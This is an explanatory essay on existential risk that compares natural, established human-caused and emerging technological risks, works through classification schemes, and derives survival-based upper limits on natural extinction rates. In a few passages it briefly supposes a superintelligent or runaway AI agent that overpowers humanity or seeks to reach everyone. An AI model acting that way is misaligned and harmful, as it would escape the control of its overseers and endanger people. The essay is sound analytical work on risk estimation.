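# Risks from emerging technologies compared with natural and established human-caused risks

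## The three classes of risk and the claim about this century

Researchers usually sort threats to humanity as a whole by their source. Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions, arise from processes that do not depend on human activity. Established human-caused risks, such as nuclear war and climate change, come from technologies and activities that have existed for decades. Emerging technological risks come from technologies whose dangerous capabilities are new or still in development. Writers most often discuss two of these, engineered pathogens (viruses or other microbes altered to be deadlier or more contagious) and advanced artificial intelligence. Since about 2000, a number of philosophers and scientists, many of them at Oxford and Cambridge, have argued that emerging technologies are the most dangerous of the three classes. Some of them also argue that this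 class accounts for most of the risk of human extinction in this century.

No engineered pathogen or AI system has yet caused a global catastrophe, whereas asteroids have left craters and nuclear weapons have devastated two Japanese cities. The class of risk said to be most probable is therefore the one with the least historical evidence. The claim may still be right, but testing it first requires careful definitions and units.

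### Existential and global catastrophe

The usual definition of the worst outcomes goes back to the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. In *Existential Risks* (2002), he graded risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly each person would fare), and reserved the word "existential" for risks that are both global and terminal. An existential catastrophe would either annihilate intelligent life originating on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The second condition includes outcomes in which people survive. Bostrom's examples include a collapse from which civilisation never recovers and a repressive world government that nobody can ever overthrow.

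Global catastrophe is a wider and vaguer category, covering serious harm on a world scale that humanity may survive. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) note in *Extinction of the human species*, a review of the research, that the term has no single precise definition. One often-used threshold comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic, 2008), an edited volume covering hazards from asteroids to nanotechnology. Baum (2009), in a review of the book, reports that the threshold was roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. The 1918 influenza, which killed somewhere between 1 and 5 per cent of the people then alive, and both world wars were well above it. None of them came close to being an existential catastrophe, and Bostrom had already placed disasters of that size, however dreadful for those who lived through them, among the "endurable" risks.

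The choice of threshold can change which class looks worst. In *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies*, Beckstead and Ord (2014) argued that human-caused existential risks are far more probable than natural ones. They also wrote that pandemics "currently pose a greater threat" than the engineered pathogens they were describing, presumably referring to ordinary outbreaks and to catastrophes short of extinction. These claims are consistent, because nature can be the likelier cause of ten million deaths and still be very unlikely to cause eight billion. An estimate made for one threshold will be badly wrong if applied to the other.

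### From an annual rate to a century

The probabilities also come in different units. Within a few pages, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins give the likelihood of one natural hazard as an average gap of millions of years between events, another as a chance over the coming century, and a third as a chance per year. The convenient common unit is the annual rate, μ, which is the chance that a catastrophe happens in a given year if it has not happened yet.

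Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use the simplest model, in which μ stays the same from year to year. The chance of getting through one year is then e^(−μ), which for small μ is very nearly 1 − μ. To get through a century humanity has to get through a hundred such years in a row, so the chances multiply and give e^(−100μ). Whatever is left over is the chance of a catastrophe at some point in the century:

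P(catastrophe within 100 years) = 1 − e^(−100μ)

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues' most cautious upper bound on the rate of natural extinction is one in 14,000 per year. At that rate, 100μ is about 0.0071, and the formula gives a risk of 0.71 per cent, or roughly one in 140, per century. Multiplying the annual rate by a hundred gives almost the same result when the rate is this low, but overstates the risk when the rate is high. A risk of 1 per cent a year comes to 63 per cent over a century, not 100 per cent, because each later year only counts if humanity has survived the earlier ones.

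Real rates change over time, but Snyder-Beattie and colleagues point out that the same formula holds if μ is the average rate over the period. A technology that poses no danger for fifty years and then a danger of 0.2 per cent a year for the next fifty carries the same risk over the century, about 9.5 per cent, as one with a steady 0.1 per cent a year. Assuming a constant rate is close enough for asteroids but poor for engineered pathogens and AI, because their capabilities are changing. An annual rate measured today, even if anyone could measure it, would not determine their total risk for the century.

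### How the third class separated from the other two

Scientists first worried seriously about human extinction because of human-caused risks that are now established but were then new. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) write that major scientific attention began after the Second World War, in response to nuclear weapons. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned in a joint manifesto that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. Worries about environmental catastrophe grew in the same decades.

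Bostrom's 2002 paper shifted the emphasis to technologies that did not exist yet. He called nuclear war and asteroid strikes "mere preludes" to the existential risks of the twenty-first century, and he gave human-made risks "the lion's share of the probability". He reasoned that humans have survived natural hazards for hundreds of thousands of years, so it would be surprising if such hazards wiped them out in the next century or two. But modern civilisation is doing things that no one has ever done on Earth before, and humans have no comparable record of surviving them. He cautioned that people can only look back on a past that their ancestors survived, so the long record of surviving natural hazards may prove less than it seems to, and he left open how much it does prove.

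When Bostrom attributes the lion's share of risk to civilisation rather than nature, he counts nuclear war as part of civilisation's share. In the same paper he ranked eleven ways in which intelligent life might come to a sudden end, in rough order of probability and more to start a discussion than to assert anything firmly. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, meaning self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, came first. Nuclear war, an established risk, came second, ahead of badly programmed superintelligence (fourth) and an engineered pathogen (fifth), the two technologies that now dominate the discussion. Asteroids came tenth and runaway global warming last. Emerging technologies therefore rank high in this early list, but largely because of nanotechnology.

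Martin Rees, a cosmologist at Cambridge and Britain's Astronomer Royal, made a similar case to the general public a year later. Rees (2003), in *A planet on the brink of oblivion*, wrote that nuclear threats would never go away but that the new century's hazards could threaten people and the environment even more. He was particularly worried about destructive power spreading to individuals. A handful of leaders could have destroyed civilisation in the twentieth century, and he thought "engineered" airborne viruses might give a single embittered loner comparable power. The contents page of his book, *Our final hour* (2003), already has something like the three classes, with separate chapters on "Post-2000 threats: terror and error", on asteroids as a "baseline" natural hazard, and on "Human threats to earth".

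Martin Rees's book is best known for giving "our present civilisation" no better than a 50-50 chance of lasting to the end of the century, as quoted in *A darker future for our pale blue dot*, a review by the British diplomat Sir Crispin Tickell. The Independent's review, *Our Final Century by Martin Rees*, called the figure "pretty much guesswork". It is a forecast for civilisation rather than for the species, and it covers environmental and astronomical dangers as well as technological ones. Because it isn't broken down by class of risk, it can't support any claim about each class's share of extinction risk.

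#### The 2014 brief

*Unprecedented Technological Risks* (2014), a Future of Humanity Institute policy brief by seven researchers from Oxford and Cambridge, including Bostrom, gave the new technologies their own name. It grouped four together: synthetic biology, which designs and builds biological systems and could produce new pathogens; geoengineering, which deliberately alters the climate; distributed manufacturing, such as 3D printing and its hypothetical successors; and artificial general intelligence, AI that can think and plan in all the domains that people can.

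Why treat such different things as one class? The brief lists five concerns that they share.

- Scale. A catastrophe could kill hundreds of millions or billions of people, and in some cases everyone.
- Difficulty of control. A nuclear bomb needs uranium-235 or plutonium-239, which are rare and which governments can guard. The knowledge and equipment for engineering a virus may be modest by comparison, so that a small state or a terrorist group could manage it.
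- Speed. Development may catch governments off guard. The atomic bombs fell on Japan six years after Einstein's first letter of warning to President Roosevelt.
- No historical frequencies. Nobody can count past cases to get a probability, and every estimate therefore includes some speculation.
- No learning by trial and error. Societies got better at handling fires and epidemics by suffering many of them, and that method fails when one event could be the last.

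These are good reasons for a government to handle the technologies together, which was the list's purpose. The seven researchers thought that officials could assess the risks in similar ways and that sensible policies would often be similar too. The list is a weaker argument that this class of risk is the most dangerous. Scale and the impossibility of trial and error apply just as much to an all-out nuclear war, and the brief opens with the atomic bomb as the earlier case of an unprecedented technological risk. Only difficulty of control both sets the new technologies apart from the bomb and gives a reason to expect more danger. The lack of historical frequencies makes the probability uncertain, which supports a high estimate no more than a low one.

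The brief also deals mostly with global catastrophe. Its main estimate, a chance above 10 per cent of a catastrophe from technology within a century, comes from participants at an Oxford conference in 2008. To calculate the expected annual loss, the researchers spread the 10 per cent evenly over the hundred years, giving 0.1 per cent a year, and assumed that the catastrophe would destroy a tenth of the value of civilisation, which they put at more than $2,000 trillion. The result is at least $200 billion a year. Losing a tenth of civilisation's value would still be far short of extinction. When the brief discusses human survival, it singles out two of the four technologies, synthetic biology and artificial general intelligence, which are the two at the centre of the later debate.

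#### Two classes or three

Nick Beckstead and Toby Ord, two of the seven, also wrote the chapter on existential risk from emerging technologies, published the same year in the annual report of the British government's Chief Scientific Adviser. There they divided existential risks into only two classes, those from nature and those from human action, and put engineered pathogens and AI in the second class with nuclear war. Eleven years later, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins made the same division, calling the classes "exogenous" and "endogenous".

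The third class comes from splitting the human-caused half of the two-way scheme into dangers that have existed for decades and dangers that are still emerging. Ord (2020) used this split to organize *The Precipice*, the book that did most to establish the three-way division. It has one chapter on natural risks, one on anthropogenic risks (nuclear weapons, climate change and other environmental damage) and one on "future risks" (pandemics, AI whose goals conflict with human ones, and dystopias). The Future of Humanity Institute, where Ord worked, described the contrast on its page about the book as one between "familiar man-made threats" and "greater risks on the horizon". People can disagree about where to draw the line, and pandemics are an obvious hard case.

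### The claim in a form that could be false

Most of the statements quoted so far are too loose to test. "Greater risks on the horizon" could mean almost anything. A version that could turn out wrong runs as follows:

*Emerging technologies hold more than half of the probability of existential catastrophe before 2100.*

The dominance claim is that P(E) / P(A) > 1/2, where E is an existential catastrophe before 2100 caused by an emerging technology and A is an existential catastrophe before 2100 from any cause. The claim is false if natural and established human-caused risks together account for half or more of the total probability. Ord's estimates put the ratio well above 1/2.

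The claim that emerging technologies dominate the risk is stronger than the older claims. Bostrom's claim that humans cause the lion's share of the risk would be correct even if nearly all of it came from nuclear war and almost none from AI. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues describe their ceiling on natural extinction as an "indirect and partial test" of the idea that human-caused risks exceed natural ones. It is at most that for the stronger claim, because a low natural risk doesn't show how human-caused risk divides between old and new sources. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins come closer when they write that technologies not yet developed "plausibly represent the greatest direct risk of human extinction". But the greatest of several risks may still be less than half of the total, and "direct" excludes the ways a nuclear war or a ruined climate might leave humanity unable to cope with something else.

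The claim is also about emerging technologies' share of the total risk, so it can be true whether the total is large or small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chances before 2100 were 0.01 per cent from nature, 0.3 per cent from established human-caused risks and 0.5 per cent from emerging technologies. The claim would be true, because emerging technologies would make up about 62 per cent of the total, even though the total was below 1 per cent. Now suppose emerging technologies carried a 5 per cent chance, and nuclear war and climate change together carried 6 per cent. The claim would be false, although emerging technologies would be ten times as dangerous as in the first case. Whether someone accepts the claim therefore doesn't show how worried they are about AI or about these risks as a whole.

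Finally, "probability" here has to mean the best estimate that present evidence supports. Bostrom illustrates this with the first atomic test in 1945. Some people at the time feared that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that it could not have, but Bostrom still counts the test as an existential risk because the people who had to decide could not yet be certain. Likewise, if humanity reaches 2100 unharmed, that alone will not show that dominance was false, any more than surviving a round of Russian roulette shows that the gun was empty. The claim depends on whether the evidence available now supports a higher probability for the emerging technologies than for everything else combined.

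## Deciding which class a risk belongs to

Pandemics are hard to classify because they can start in different ways. A virus can pass from a bat to a farmer, escape from a laboratory freezer, or come from a deliberate attempt to make something deadlier than anything in nature. To estimate how much of this century's risk comes from emerging technologies, we have to decide which class each of these belongs to. We can classify most cases by answering four questions.

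1. Origin: would the hazard arise without human activity? (A hazard is the event or process that does the harm, such as an impact or an outbreak, as distinct from whatever makes society fragile when it comes.)
2. Existence: does the dangerous capability exist now?
3. Record: have people lived with the hazard for a long time, under conditions like today's?
4. Change: is the capability, or access to it, still changing quickly?

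A risk is natural if the hazard would arise without human activity. A risk that depends on human activity is either emerging or established. It is emerging if the dangerous capability does not exist yet, or if it is too new or changing too fast for experience to be much of a guide. It is established if people have had the capability for decades and it is changing slowly.

Speed of change matters because a safety record is only informative if the technology stays roughly the same. Ten safe years with a weak technology are little evidence that a strong one is safe. Faster change also makes it harder for the institutions that are supposed to manage a technology's risks to keep up, according to *Existential risk and rapid technological change*, a study of biotechnology and AI by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR).

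Climate change fits the established class less well than nuclear war does. It counts as established because the means of causing it are old and familiar. People have burned fossil fuels on a large scale for well over a century, but nobody has experienced a world several degrees warmer, which makes the worst outcomes harder to estimate.

### Hard cases

| Case | Arises without human activity? | Capability exists? | Record under similar conditions? | Changing quickly? | Class |
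|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons in 1939 | No | No | None | Yes | Emerging |
| Nuclear weapons in 1950 | No | Yes | Five years | Yes | Emerging |
| Nuclear weapons now | No | Yes | About eight decades | Slowly | Established |
| Natural disease spread by air travel | Yes | Yes | Decades | Travel is, the disease less so | Natural |
| Accidental release of a stored natural strain | No | Yes | Decades | Slowly | Established |
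| Solar geoengineering | No | Not at full scale | None | Possibly | Emerging |
| Mirror bacteria | No | No | None | Yes | Emerging |
| Present-day AI systems | No | In part | A few years | Yes | Emerging |

In 1939 physicists had only just discovered how to split the uranium nucleus, and a bomb was a conjecture. By 1950 the United States and the Soviet Union both had atomic bombs, but the world had only five years of experience with them and none with the far more powerful hydrogen bomb, which was first tested two years later. Nuclear war is now an established risk, because nine states have nuclear weapons and the world has lived with them for about eight decades.

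Nuclear war might not remain entirely an established risk. In *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper on law and existential risk first published in 2018, Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024) point out that AI-assisted surveillance could expose nuclear forces that used to be safely hidden, upsetting the deterrence that depends on them. Decades of experience with the old balance would then be a poor guide to the new one, so part of the risk of nuclear war would again count as emerging.

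A natural disease spread by air travel has a natural source and a human-made means of transport. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) describe a modern pandemic as the coupling of something that copies itself to a highly connected human network. They also note that population growth has made natural pandemics more likely. The disease is still best classed as natural, because the pathogen evolves without human involvement. But most of the plagues that humanity survived spread at the speed of a ship or a horse, whereas airlines carried about 4 billion passengers in 2019, twice as many as in 2000. Modern medicine, on the other hand, reduces the danger. A natural risk can therefore have only a short record under present conditions.

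The release of a stored strain is the reverse case, because the microbe is natural but the event is not. Smallpox no longer circulates, so an outbreak from a broken vial could happen only because a laboratory had kept the virus. That makes the risk human-caused. It is also established, since nobody designed the strain and laboratories have stored dangerous microbes for decades. If the laboratory had first altered the strain to spread more easily, the risk would be emerging. Avin and colleagues instead treat a laboratory release as a subtype of natural pandemic, because the disease attacks the same bodily systems and spreads in the same ways. That is reasonable for planning hospitals, but in a test of the dominance claim it would count a human-caused risk as natural. Treating every laboratory accident as engineered would be equally wrong, because it would count established risks as emerging.

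Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight away, most often by spraying fine particles into the stratosphere. Nobody has done this on a significant scale, so it is an emerging risk. In *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the field by researchers at Oxford and Cambridge, Cremer and Kemp (2021) describe a "termination shock", in which the spraying stops for a prolonged period and the warming it had been masking arrives quickly. They suggest that a volcanic eruption, a solar flare or a nuclear war might stop the spraying. The resulting catastrophe would require both an emerging technology and a cause from another class, and the four questions don't settle which of the two to attribute it to.

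Mirror bacteria are much easier to classify. They are hypothetical synthetic microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, so the risk they pose is an emerging one. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. If everyone complies, the risk will stay in that class.

For present-day AI, the answer to the existence question is "in part", because it depends on the capability. Liu and colleagues separate the standard worry, a superintelligence that people could not outmanoeuvre, from narrower uses such as mass surveillance and automated hacking. The narrower capabilities exist now, but nobody has shown that a present system could overpower humanity. The risk is still emerging under either reading, because AI systems are changing so quickly that any record they have is mostly of weaker systems.

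### Emerging is a stage

Nuclear weapons moved from the emerging class to the established one, though the ways a nuclear war might start stayed much the same. Leaders could misread a situation in 1950, and they still can. "Emerging" therefore describes how developed a technology is and how much experience people have with it, not the kind of cause behind a risk. The risks from an emerging technology can come from terrorism, accidents or reckless competition.

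This creates a problem for the dominance claim, which covers the whole period to 2100. By 2090, AI of today's kind will be older than nuclear weapons were in 2000, and a historian then might well call it established. If labels could change during the period, the share of risk from emerging technologies would depend on how quickly people got used to new technologies. Each technology therefore has to keep the label it has at the date of the estimate. For someone estimating now, a catastrophe caused by AI in 2090 counts as an emerging-technology risk.

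Bostrom's caution about the record of surviving natural hazards also applies to established technologies. A technology becomes established only if people survive its early years, so established technologies look safer than new ones partly because of this selection effect.

### Rival ways to sort

In the 1990s the sociologist Anthony Giddens divided risks into external and manufactured. External risks come from nature. Manufactured risks come from modernisation itself, especially from science and technology, and have little history to learn from. Giddens was interested in how societies had come to worry more about what they do to nature than about what nature does to them. For that purpose it makes sense to class both climate change and AI as manufactured risks, but the dominance claim depends on telling them apart.

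The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, used four classes in its 2015 report on twelve risks to civilisation: current, exogenic (from outside human activity), emerging, and global policy risks. It put pandemics under current risks and synthetic biology under emerging ones, whereas Ord later put natural and engineered pandemics together in his chapter on future risks. Neither choice is a mistake, but part of any difference between the two schemes' totals comes from how they classify risks, not from different views of the risks themselves. The foundation's fourth class has one entry, bad global governance, which is closer to a reason why other hazards might do more damage than to a hazard in the usual sense.

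Other researchers classify catastrophes by how they unfold instead of by their source. Avin and colleagues break each scenario into three parts: the critical systems that fail, the mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and the human failures to prevent or limit it. An asteroid impact, a volcanic super-eruption and a nuclear war start very differently, but all three could put enough dust or smoke into the air to block sunlight and ruin harvests for years. Someone who studied each hazard alone might spend everything on deflecting asteroids or dismantling warheads, and miss that a way to produce food without much sunlight would help against all three. In practice, the published table covers only eight scenarios, and it leaves out the human failures because adding them would split every scenario into many finer ones.

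*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) gives each risk a separate label for each of the three defences it must get past to kill everyone. People may prevent the catastrophe, respond before it becomes global, or be resilient enough that some survive and recover. If terrorists release an engineered virus, the risk is malicious in origin, cascading in how it grows, and a "vector" risk at the last stage, because people carry the virus to wherever other people are.

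Nuclear war can belong to more than one class under this scheme. If a false alarm leads to a nuclear winter, in which smoke blocks the sun and crops fail, it is an accident that destroys humanity's habitat. If a conventional war escalates to nuclear war, permanently wrecks civilisation and leaves the survivors to die out in some later disaster, it is a conflict that destroys a capability. Better warning systems are a useful precaution against the first, and diplomacy against the second.

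The label for an AI risk can also become outdated. In 2020 Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the risk from a runaway AI agent "unseen", meaning that a small group might trigger it without knowing that harm was possible. They used this label because nobody then knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave that way. Once developers know that a system might do so, the same event counts as an accident.

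Liu and colleagues define existential risk with a formula borrowed from disaster studies:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

The hazard is the external source of danger. Vulnerability is a weakness in human systems that makes people more likely to succumb to it, and exposure is the extent and nature of the contact between hazard and vulnerability. Because these factors are multiplied, a severe hazard does little harm to a society that is neither exposed nor vulnerable to it, while a modest one may ruin a society that is both. Vulnerabilities can come from human nature or neglect, and people build some on purpose. Liu and colleagues call the resulting slow disasters "boring apocalypses" and think they may be more likely than sudden ones. AI might contribute to one without becoming superintelligent, for instance if automated propaganda and lost jobs damaged trust so badly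 that governments could no longer cooperate against climate change or engineered diseases.

### The objection to sorting by hazard

Cremer and Kemp reject the three-way division into "Natural", "Anthropogenic" and "Future" risks as simplistic. They argue that most texts on existential risk treat a hazard as if it were the whole risk. In their view, the right question about climate change is how much it adds to the overall chance of extinction, given the state of the world and everything else happening in it, not whether it could kill everyone. Research on complex systems extends this idea by treating humanity as facing one catastrophic risk, to which asteroids, warheads and fragile supply chains all contribute.

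This is right as an objection to the way people often talk. The risk of extinction from asteroids depends on how likely a large impact is to kill everyone, as well as on how often large impacts happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large impact this century is 1 in 100,000 and that such an impact would have a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The risk of extinction is then 1 in 10 million. If the food system became so fragile that the 1 per cent rose to 5 per cent, the risk would rise to 1 in 2 million, even though the chance of an impact had stayed the same.

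But the example also shows that someone can sort risks by hazard and still account for vulnerability by including it in the second number. The mistake is leaving that number out or assuming it never changes, and an estimator can avoid both while keeping the classes.

Risks that interact are harder to classify. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues warn that two global catastrophes in quick succession might cause extinction where neither would have done so alone. Their example is the deadliest accident in aviation history, in which two aircraft collided on a runway. Extra planes had been sent there after a terrorist attack at another airport, and because of the congestion, taxiing aircraft were no longer kept away from those taking off. The deaths could be counted under either terrorism or airport accidents, and anyone compiling a table with one row for each would have to choose. The termination shock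 raises the same problem on a larger scale. It's best to record such cases separately as joint catastrophes, because forcing them into one class obscures each class's share of the total.

Cremer and Kemp's third complaint bears most directly on the dominance claim. They say that if researchers look for single hazards that could kill everyone directly, speculative ones will rank high, because it is easier to invent scenarios about a machine that nobody has built than about a climate that scientists have measured for decades. A field that works like this "will end up writing science fiction". This is a serious worry about how people arrive at high numbers for AI, but less of a worry about the classes. Putting the risks with no record in their own class makes it easier to see that their estimates rest on argument, which a single overall figure for catastrophic risk would hide.

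Researchers also need a list of hazards to study vulnerability. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places would best withstand a global catastrophe, covers seven kinds of event, from nuclear war and pandemics to geomagnetic storms. Strengths such as isolation, self-sufficiency in food and good government help against many of them. Australia does well across the widest range. But no place is resilient against everything, and the strengths often conflict, so preparing for one scenario can leave a place less ready for another. Choosing which to prepare for requires knowing how likely each scenario is. The review doesn't cover an AI system that is trying to reach everybody, and being an island would presumably help less against that.

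Cremer and Kemp say researchers should keep studying hazards but also make more complex assessments, including of "response risks", the dangers people create while trying to reduce other dangers, such as through geoengineering. In 2021 they complained that alternative frameworks had been little used. That has changed at least in Cambridge, where Avin and colleagues' scheme has provided a framework for much of the work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, according to the highlights printed with a 2024 reprint of their paper.

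### Which classification suits estimation

The classifications conflict less than the dispute suggests, because they serve different purposes. Avin and colleagues wanted to find precautions that work against several threats, identify which experts to involve, and point out neglected areas. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues chose their categories based on how each would affect policy, and they regard their scheme and Avin's as complementary. Liu and colleagues wanted to give lawyers and regulators more options than technical fixes.

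For estimating a probability, the kind of evidence available matters most. ÓhÉigeartaigh reports that the data for natural threats are more robust and that the uncertainty about human-caused ones is far greater. The four questions also sort risks by the evidence available. If a hazard has a long record under conditions like today's, an estimator can start by counting past events. With a few decades of record, counting gives only a rough answer and must be supplemented with near misses and models. With no record, the estimator has to reason about what the technology could do and who might use it. Avin and colleagues' scheme would group asteroids with nuclear war because both threaten the food supply, but an estimator would have to separate them, since craters are evidence about asteroid impacts and not about nuclear war. Avin and colleagues themselves return to origins when they comment on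 likelihood, writing that human-caused risks are far more likely than natural ones to bring about a severe global catastrophe.

The rival schemes are still useful once a risk has its class. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues turn their three defences into a calculation:

p = c × g × e

Here p is the probability that a given risk causes human extinction by some date, c is the probability that it causes a catastrophe, g is the probability that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and e is the probability that such a global catastrophe kills everyone. With invented values of 10 per cent for c, 20 per cent for g and 1 per cent for e, p is 0.02 per cent. Halving any of the three factors halves p. The estimate now includes vulnerability, because g and e both depend on how well society copes.

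The formula also shows where evidence is lacking. For a large asteroid, g is close to 1 because there is no small stage at which to respond, and astronomers know a good deal about c. For an engineered pathogen, all three factors are uncertain. Liu and colleagues' formula is harder to use this way because vulnerability and exposure have no agreed units, so it works better as a checklist.

Ignoring changes in human vulnerability would distort the comparison most for natural risks. The case for thinking these risks small rests on humanity's long survival, and Cremer and Kemp observe that the figures usually quoted assume people today are exactly as vulnerable as people in the Palaeolithic. Baum (2022), in *Assessing Natural Global Catastrophic Risks*, argues that the inference from deep history is flawed and that natural risks may be significantly larger than earlier analyses found. People today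 can lose power grids, which Stone Age people never had, but they also have grain stores and telescopes to protect them. An asteroid impact is a natural risk in any century, but how much the long record tells us about the next one depends on whether people have become more or less vulnerable.

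## Setting an upper limit on natural risk

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues use the length of time that humans have survived to set an upper limit on the risk of natural extinction. If natural extinction were likely in any given year, humanity would almost certainly not have lasted this long. This method doesn't require past cases of human extinction, of which there are none. It also covers unknown hazards, which would be left out of an estimate made by adding up the chance that each known hazard would kill everyone.

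### From survival time to a limit

If the annual extinction rate μ is constant, the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt). Since humans have survived, the same expression gives the likelihood of μ, which is the probability of that survival if μ were the true rate. At a rate of one in a million per year, humanity would have had an 82 per cent chance of lasting 200,000 years. At one in 10,000 per year, the chance would have been about one in 500 million.

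To get a limit, we choose a likelihood L that is too small to take seriously and solve e^(−μt) = L for the rate:

μ = ln(1/L) / t

The oldest fossils of anatomically modern humans in Ethiopia are about 195,000 years old, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues set t at 200,000 for their most cautious limits. If L is one in a million, ln(1/L) is 13.8, and dividing by 200,000 gives 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ per year, or about one in 14,000. If L is one in ten, ln(1/L) is 2.3 and the limit is 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, or one in 87,000. Taking the record back 2 million years, to the origin of the genus *Homo*, lowers the one-in-ten limit to 1.2 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 870,000. (Strictly, these are relative likelihoods, which compare each rate with a rate of one in 100 million per year. Survival would have been almost certain at that rate, so the comparison barely changes the numbers.)

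The formula 1 − e^(−100μ) converts each limit to a century.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Limit per year, L = 1 in 10 | Per century | Limit per year, L = 1 in a million | Per century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern human fossils, Ethiopia | 200,000 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.12% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.7% |
| Early fossils, Morocco | 315,000 | 7.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07% | 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.4% |
| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 3.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.04% | 2.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.2% |
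| Origin of *Homo* | 2 million | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.012% | 6.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.07% |

The limits in the bottom row are the tightest and the easiest to dispute. Our line has survived for 2 million years, but *Homo erectus*, *Homo habilis* and the Neanderthals, all species much like ours, died out during that time. Counting the whole genus as one survivor leaves out those extinctions. Ord's figure of one in 10,000 for all natural risk this century is close to the tightest limit in the table, so it depends on more than the 200,000-year record.

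"One in a million" here is the chance that humans would have survived if the true rate were exactly at the limit, not the chance that the true rate is above it. Suppose someone first thought that a rate of 6.9 × 10⁻⁵ and a rate near zero were equally likely. After learning that humans have survived for 200,000 years, they should give the higher rate a probability of about one in a million. If the higher rate were instead 1.2 × 10⁻⁵, they should still give it a probability of about 9 per cent. The one-in-ten limits are therefore fairly weak evidence, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues claim only "modest confidence" for them.

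#### Unknown hazards

The method covers hazards that nobody has discovered. If asteroids cause extinction at a rate μ₁, eruptions at μ₂ and some unknown process at μ₃, the chance of surviving all three for t years is e^(−(μ₁+μ₂+μ₃)t), so the limit applies to the sum of the rates. An unknown process would have killed people in the Stone Age too, and if it were frequent, humans would probably not be here.

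#### Why a limit is not an estimate

The likelihood e^(−μt) is highest when μ is zero and falls as μ rises. Long survival is therefore evidence against high rates, but it barely helps distinguish a rate of one in 10 million from one in a billion. Similarly, a driver who has gone a year without a crash can infer that she doesn't crash every week, but she can't tell whether she will crash once in ten years or never. It is therefore reasonable to conclude from the record that natural risk is below 0.7 per cent per century, but not that it equals 0.7 per cent.

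An actual estimate requires a further assumption. Baum uses an engineering formula for equipment that has never failed, P = 1/(3n), where n is the number of periods without a failure. For 200,000 years, it gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶ per year, or roughly 0.02 per cent per century. The 3 is a convention, and a shorter record gives a higher estimate even if the underlying risk is the same.

Beckstead and Ord used a simpler version of the survival argument in 2014. *Homo sapiens* is about 2,000 centuries old, and they argued that a species facing a risk of 1 in 500 per century would have had less than a 2 per cent chance of lasting that long. They made the same claim for a risk of 1 in 5,000 over the 18,000 centuries that *Homo erectus* survived. The first claim is correct, since (1 − 1/500)^2,000 is 1.8 per cent. But (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000 is 2.7 per cent, so the second limit has to rise to about 1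 in 4,600 to bring the chance below 2 per cent. The error makes little practical difference, and both limits are close to those that Snyder-Beattie and Ord later published with Bonsall.

### The anthropic shadow

Only a species that has survived can study the fossil record, so the record is subject to the observation selection effect that Bostrom warned about in 2002. In *Anthropic Shadow*, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) tried to work out how much this effect matters. The shadow is the set of past catastrophes that would have left nobody alive to find evidence of them.

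Their simplest model has one possible catastrophe, with probability P, and a chance Q that humans survive it. Among worlds that still have people, the share with the catastrophe in their past is

PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

Ćirković and colleagues give the example of an enormous volcanic eruption that has a 50 per cent chance of happening in a million years and that humans have a 10 per cent chance of surviving. Out of 1,000 Earths, the eruption would happen on 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. Together with the 500 undisturbed Earths, that leaves 550 with people on them, of which 50, or 9 per cent, have an eruption in their past. People who took 9 per cent as the true chance of an eruption would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. The error grows without limit as the chance of survival, Q, approaches zero, so they conclude that we can learn nothing from a record of survival about events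 that would certainly kill everyone.

They apply this to Piet Hut and Martin Rees's 1983 argument that particle accelerators could not trigger a collapse of the vacuum, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would destroy everything it reached. Cosmic rays have been colliding with the Earth and the Moon for 4.5 billion years, at higher energies than accelerators produce, without causing such a collapse. But if one had happened here, no one would be alive to discuss it.

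Evidence from beyond the Earth can avoid the problem. Astronomers can count asteroids with telescopes and supernovae in other galaxies, and neither count depends on what happened to hit the Earth. Eruptions are harder because nearly all the evidence of how often they happen comes from the Earth itself. Ćirković and colleagues report that Max Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's formation date to set an upper limit on the rate of vacuum collapse. If something were destroying planets frequently, observers would mostly find themselves on planets that had formed early. The Earth formed relatively late, which suggests a rate below one in a billion per year.

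#### Four models of how observers arise

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues apply similar reasoning to their own limit. They suppose that after *Homo sapiens* appears, it must still reach a stage they call "observerhood", at which it can collect and analyse data on its own survival. They then calculate the likelihood of each extinction rate given that humans reached that stage before dying out. The answer depends on how observerhood arrives, and they try four possibilities:

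- by chance, in a single step, at a constant rate (as if one lucky mutation had made language possible);
- by chance, in a single step, at a rate that rises over time, for instance because populations grow denser;
- by chance, through several steps that have to happen in order;
- after a fixed number of years, with no luck involved.

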